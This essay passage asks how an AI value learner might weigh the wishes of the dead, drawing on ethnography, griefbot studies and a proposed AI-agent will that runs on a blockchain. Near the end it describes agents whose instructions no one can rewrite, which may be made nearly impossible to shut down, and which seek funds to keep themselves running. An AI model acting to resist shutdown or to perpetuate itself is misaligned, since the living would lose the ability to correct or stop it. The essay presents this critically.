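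Whether a wish survives the discovery that a belief behind it is false depends on why the person had the wish. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred comes from an imaginary island where people believe in celestial beings of pure energy. He hopes to become one and stop hating anybody. His wish grows stronger even after he learns that these beings are a myth, presumably because he cared about being free of hatred. Similarly, a Merina daughter who learned that her dead mother could not feel cold might still want to wrap her, much as sceptical Vezo adults still take part in offerings.

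If the dead are gone, better knowledge would undermine the policy of treating ancestors as present most, because the ancestors' new requests come from nobody. Defenders of the policy can fairly reply that a test based on better knowledge is not neutral, since the sceptics' wishes would change instead if the dead do survive. But the system then has to decide whether the dead survive before it can apply its own rule.

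In the meantime, the value learner could take account of its uncertainty. If there is a small chance that the father is hungry, a bowl of rice is a cheap precaution, while sixteen buffaloes would be an expensive one. Many families seem to reason this way when they give the dead food every day but put off rebuilding the tomb.

Yudkowsky would not want an ordinary helper to correct people so freely. He thought that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to if the helper explained it. If the friend, Fred, hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this standard, a household assistant should order the rice even if its designers are certain that nobody will eat it.

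### Far more dead than living

By common estimates, about 100 billion people have died and a little over 8 billion are alive. If every person, living or dead, had one vote, the dead would win whenever they agreed with one another. Even if each dead person counted for only a twentieth as much as a living one, the dead would together count for as much as 5 billion living people.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the more people a system serves, the less their preferences overlap. If "human values" means what everyone wants, the set is effectively empty even when only the living are counted. Adding the dead, who include crusaders and the people they fought, would not create more agreement.

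The number of dead people is less of a problem if the system counts only wishes that present events can still affect. A medieval farmer mostly wanted enough to eat, healthy children and a landlord who left him alone, and nobody can give him these now. His remaining wishes might be for prayers or for his descendants to keep his faith. But billions of wishes like the last one could weigh heavily against living people who have changed their religion.

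A system could limit itself to wishes for which good evidence survives. This would exclude nearly all of the dead and favor kings, authors and landowners, who left records of what they wanted, over slaves, most of whom did not. Rainitaba's wish to lie in the river is known only because a descendant told the story to an anthropologist. The system could instead give a dead person less weight as time passes, as the German court did for reputation, though Scarre would object that a wrong to someone long dead is no smaller.

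Counting only the living avoids this problem completely, which may be the best practical reason to do it. Treating ancestors as family members also avoids much of it, because a Suku lineage, for example, has to meet the claims of its own elders, not those of 100 billion strangers.

### The dead cannot correct mistakes

Living people can tell the system when they change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which of a person's moral preferences an AI should follow when those preferences change, and notes that a record of choices does not reveal why they changed. When a person dies, the record stops. A father who asked for twenty-four buffaloes in 1990 may not have foreseen what they would cost in 2026, or that his granddaughter would need school fees.

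The system could estimate what the father would have said if he had known. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Lemonade is usually a good guess, and the friend can object if it is a bad one, but the dead father can't correct the system. If it concludes that he would have preferred to pay the school fees, nobody else can contradict it with his authority, and his relatives may have strong reasons to agree.

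A system that counts the dead should stay closer to what they said than it would with the living. It might lower the number of buffaloes someone requested for his funeral because prices had risen. It should be much slower to conclude that a lifelong believer would, after enough reflection, have lost his faith and no longer wanted a religious funeral. But staying close to their words also preserves their errors. A man who told his family never to let a daughter inherit land might have changed his mind if he had lived to see her run the farm.

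### Who speaks for them

Someone has to tell the system what the dead want, and the more weight it gives the dead, the more that person can influence its decisions. Suppose an uncle would gain prestige from a large funeral and reports that the father's stake was 30, not 10. The weight the father needs for the system to choose the large funeral then falls from 0.8 to about 0.27. The uncle may not be lying, since he may remember only the conversations that suited him.

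AI imitations of the dead make this problem worse. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser who helped families choose universities and careers, died in March 2026, and independent developers soon released unofficial AI versions of him. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied 115 posts about these versions on the platform Xiaohongshu. One commenter who had used one said it repeated the user's own inclinations in Zhang's style. Another complained that a version would not keep up with changes in the job market. One developer proposed collecting other people's opinions, rewriting them to sound like Zhang and training the model on them. If a value learner consulted that model about Zhang's wishes, it would count those people's opinions a second time and attribute them to Zhang.

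Some commenters also objected to making Zhang go on working after death, when he could no longer refuse. Chinese law lets close relatives protect some of a dead person's interests, including those in their name and likeness, and in September 2026 the country's highest court issued guidance on AI uses that infringe these interests. The law gives Zhang's family a say, though they may want something different from what he wanted.

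*Beloved Afterlives* (2026), also by Shi and DiFranzo, examined the public documents of 93 systems. Fifty-three were for representing or commemorating dead people, 17 were for dead pets, and the rest could copy a voice or personality for such uses. Eighty-two of the 93 had little public information about consent or who had the authority to create a representation, and 82 had little about how to object. The companies may have private procedures, which the study did not test, but a sister who finds a chatbot of her brother online would not know about them.

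Shi and DiFranzo propose letting affected people ask for notice, review or correction, without giving each of them an equal veto. A value learner could use a similar rule. Before acting on a report of what a dead man wanted, it could tell the other relatives, ask for independent evidence and give less weight to testimony from anyone who stands to gain. These checks would also suit a family that believes its ancestor is present, since the groom in Bao'an wanted a second opinion.

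### Wills carried out by AI agents

A person could avoid relying on relatives by leaving instructions to an AI agent before dying. Hu and Long (2026) designed a will of this kind in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*. Once others confirm the death, the agent starts acting, using money and memories the person left it. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, and buys its own computing power. No relative, court or company could rewrite its instructions. The project is speculative. Volunteers draft wills with the help of an AI interviewer and rehearse how their agents would behave, for example with a grieving relative, but none of the agents has been switched on.

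Hu and Long describe early observations from an unfinished study. One participant wanted an agent to keep improving their photographs on social media for ever, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". A Christian who regretted past wrongs asked whether an agent's gifts to the victims would still count after death. Some participants influenced by Buddhism wanted their agents to go on earning merit for their future lives. These are real statements by living people, but the interviewer may have prompted wishes that they did not have before the interview.

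One participant, from a family that honours its ancestors, suggested that the agent greet the grandchildren at Qingming and bless them for the year, and that they send it cryptocurrency. Burnt paper money "never arrives", the participant said, but the agent could spend cryptocurrency on its own upkeep. Hu and Long remark that the ancestors given the most money would live longest. People in Ch'inan also expected a neglected ancestor to suffer, but they had no way to check how much money he had.

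Such an agent gives a value learner clear instructions from someone who has died, so nobody has to guess what he said or rely on a relative's memory. It does much less to guard against mistakes in those instructions. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. Hu and Long observe that a faithful agent would have burned them. On the desire account, Brod may have harmed Kafka, while millions of readers have gained. An unchangeable will would leave no one free to weigh that possible harm against the readers' gain.

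Hu and Long recognise the danger, and call the need to trust living people a "safety valve" because executors and courts can adapt old instructions to new circumstances. Their design lets an author say in advance who may shut the agent down, such as a group of descendants, a court or a vote of the community. A cautious author would probably choose at least one. An author who trusted nobody might make shutdown nearly impossible, and the living would have to put up with his decisions long after everyone who knew him had died.

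The agent also has needs in a limited sense, since it may eventually go dormant if the grandchildren stop paying. That would be bad for their grandfather if he wanted it to continue, but it would not make him hungry. A system that counted him should not count the agent as a second grandfather, even if the agent asked for money.
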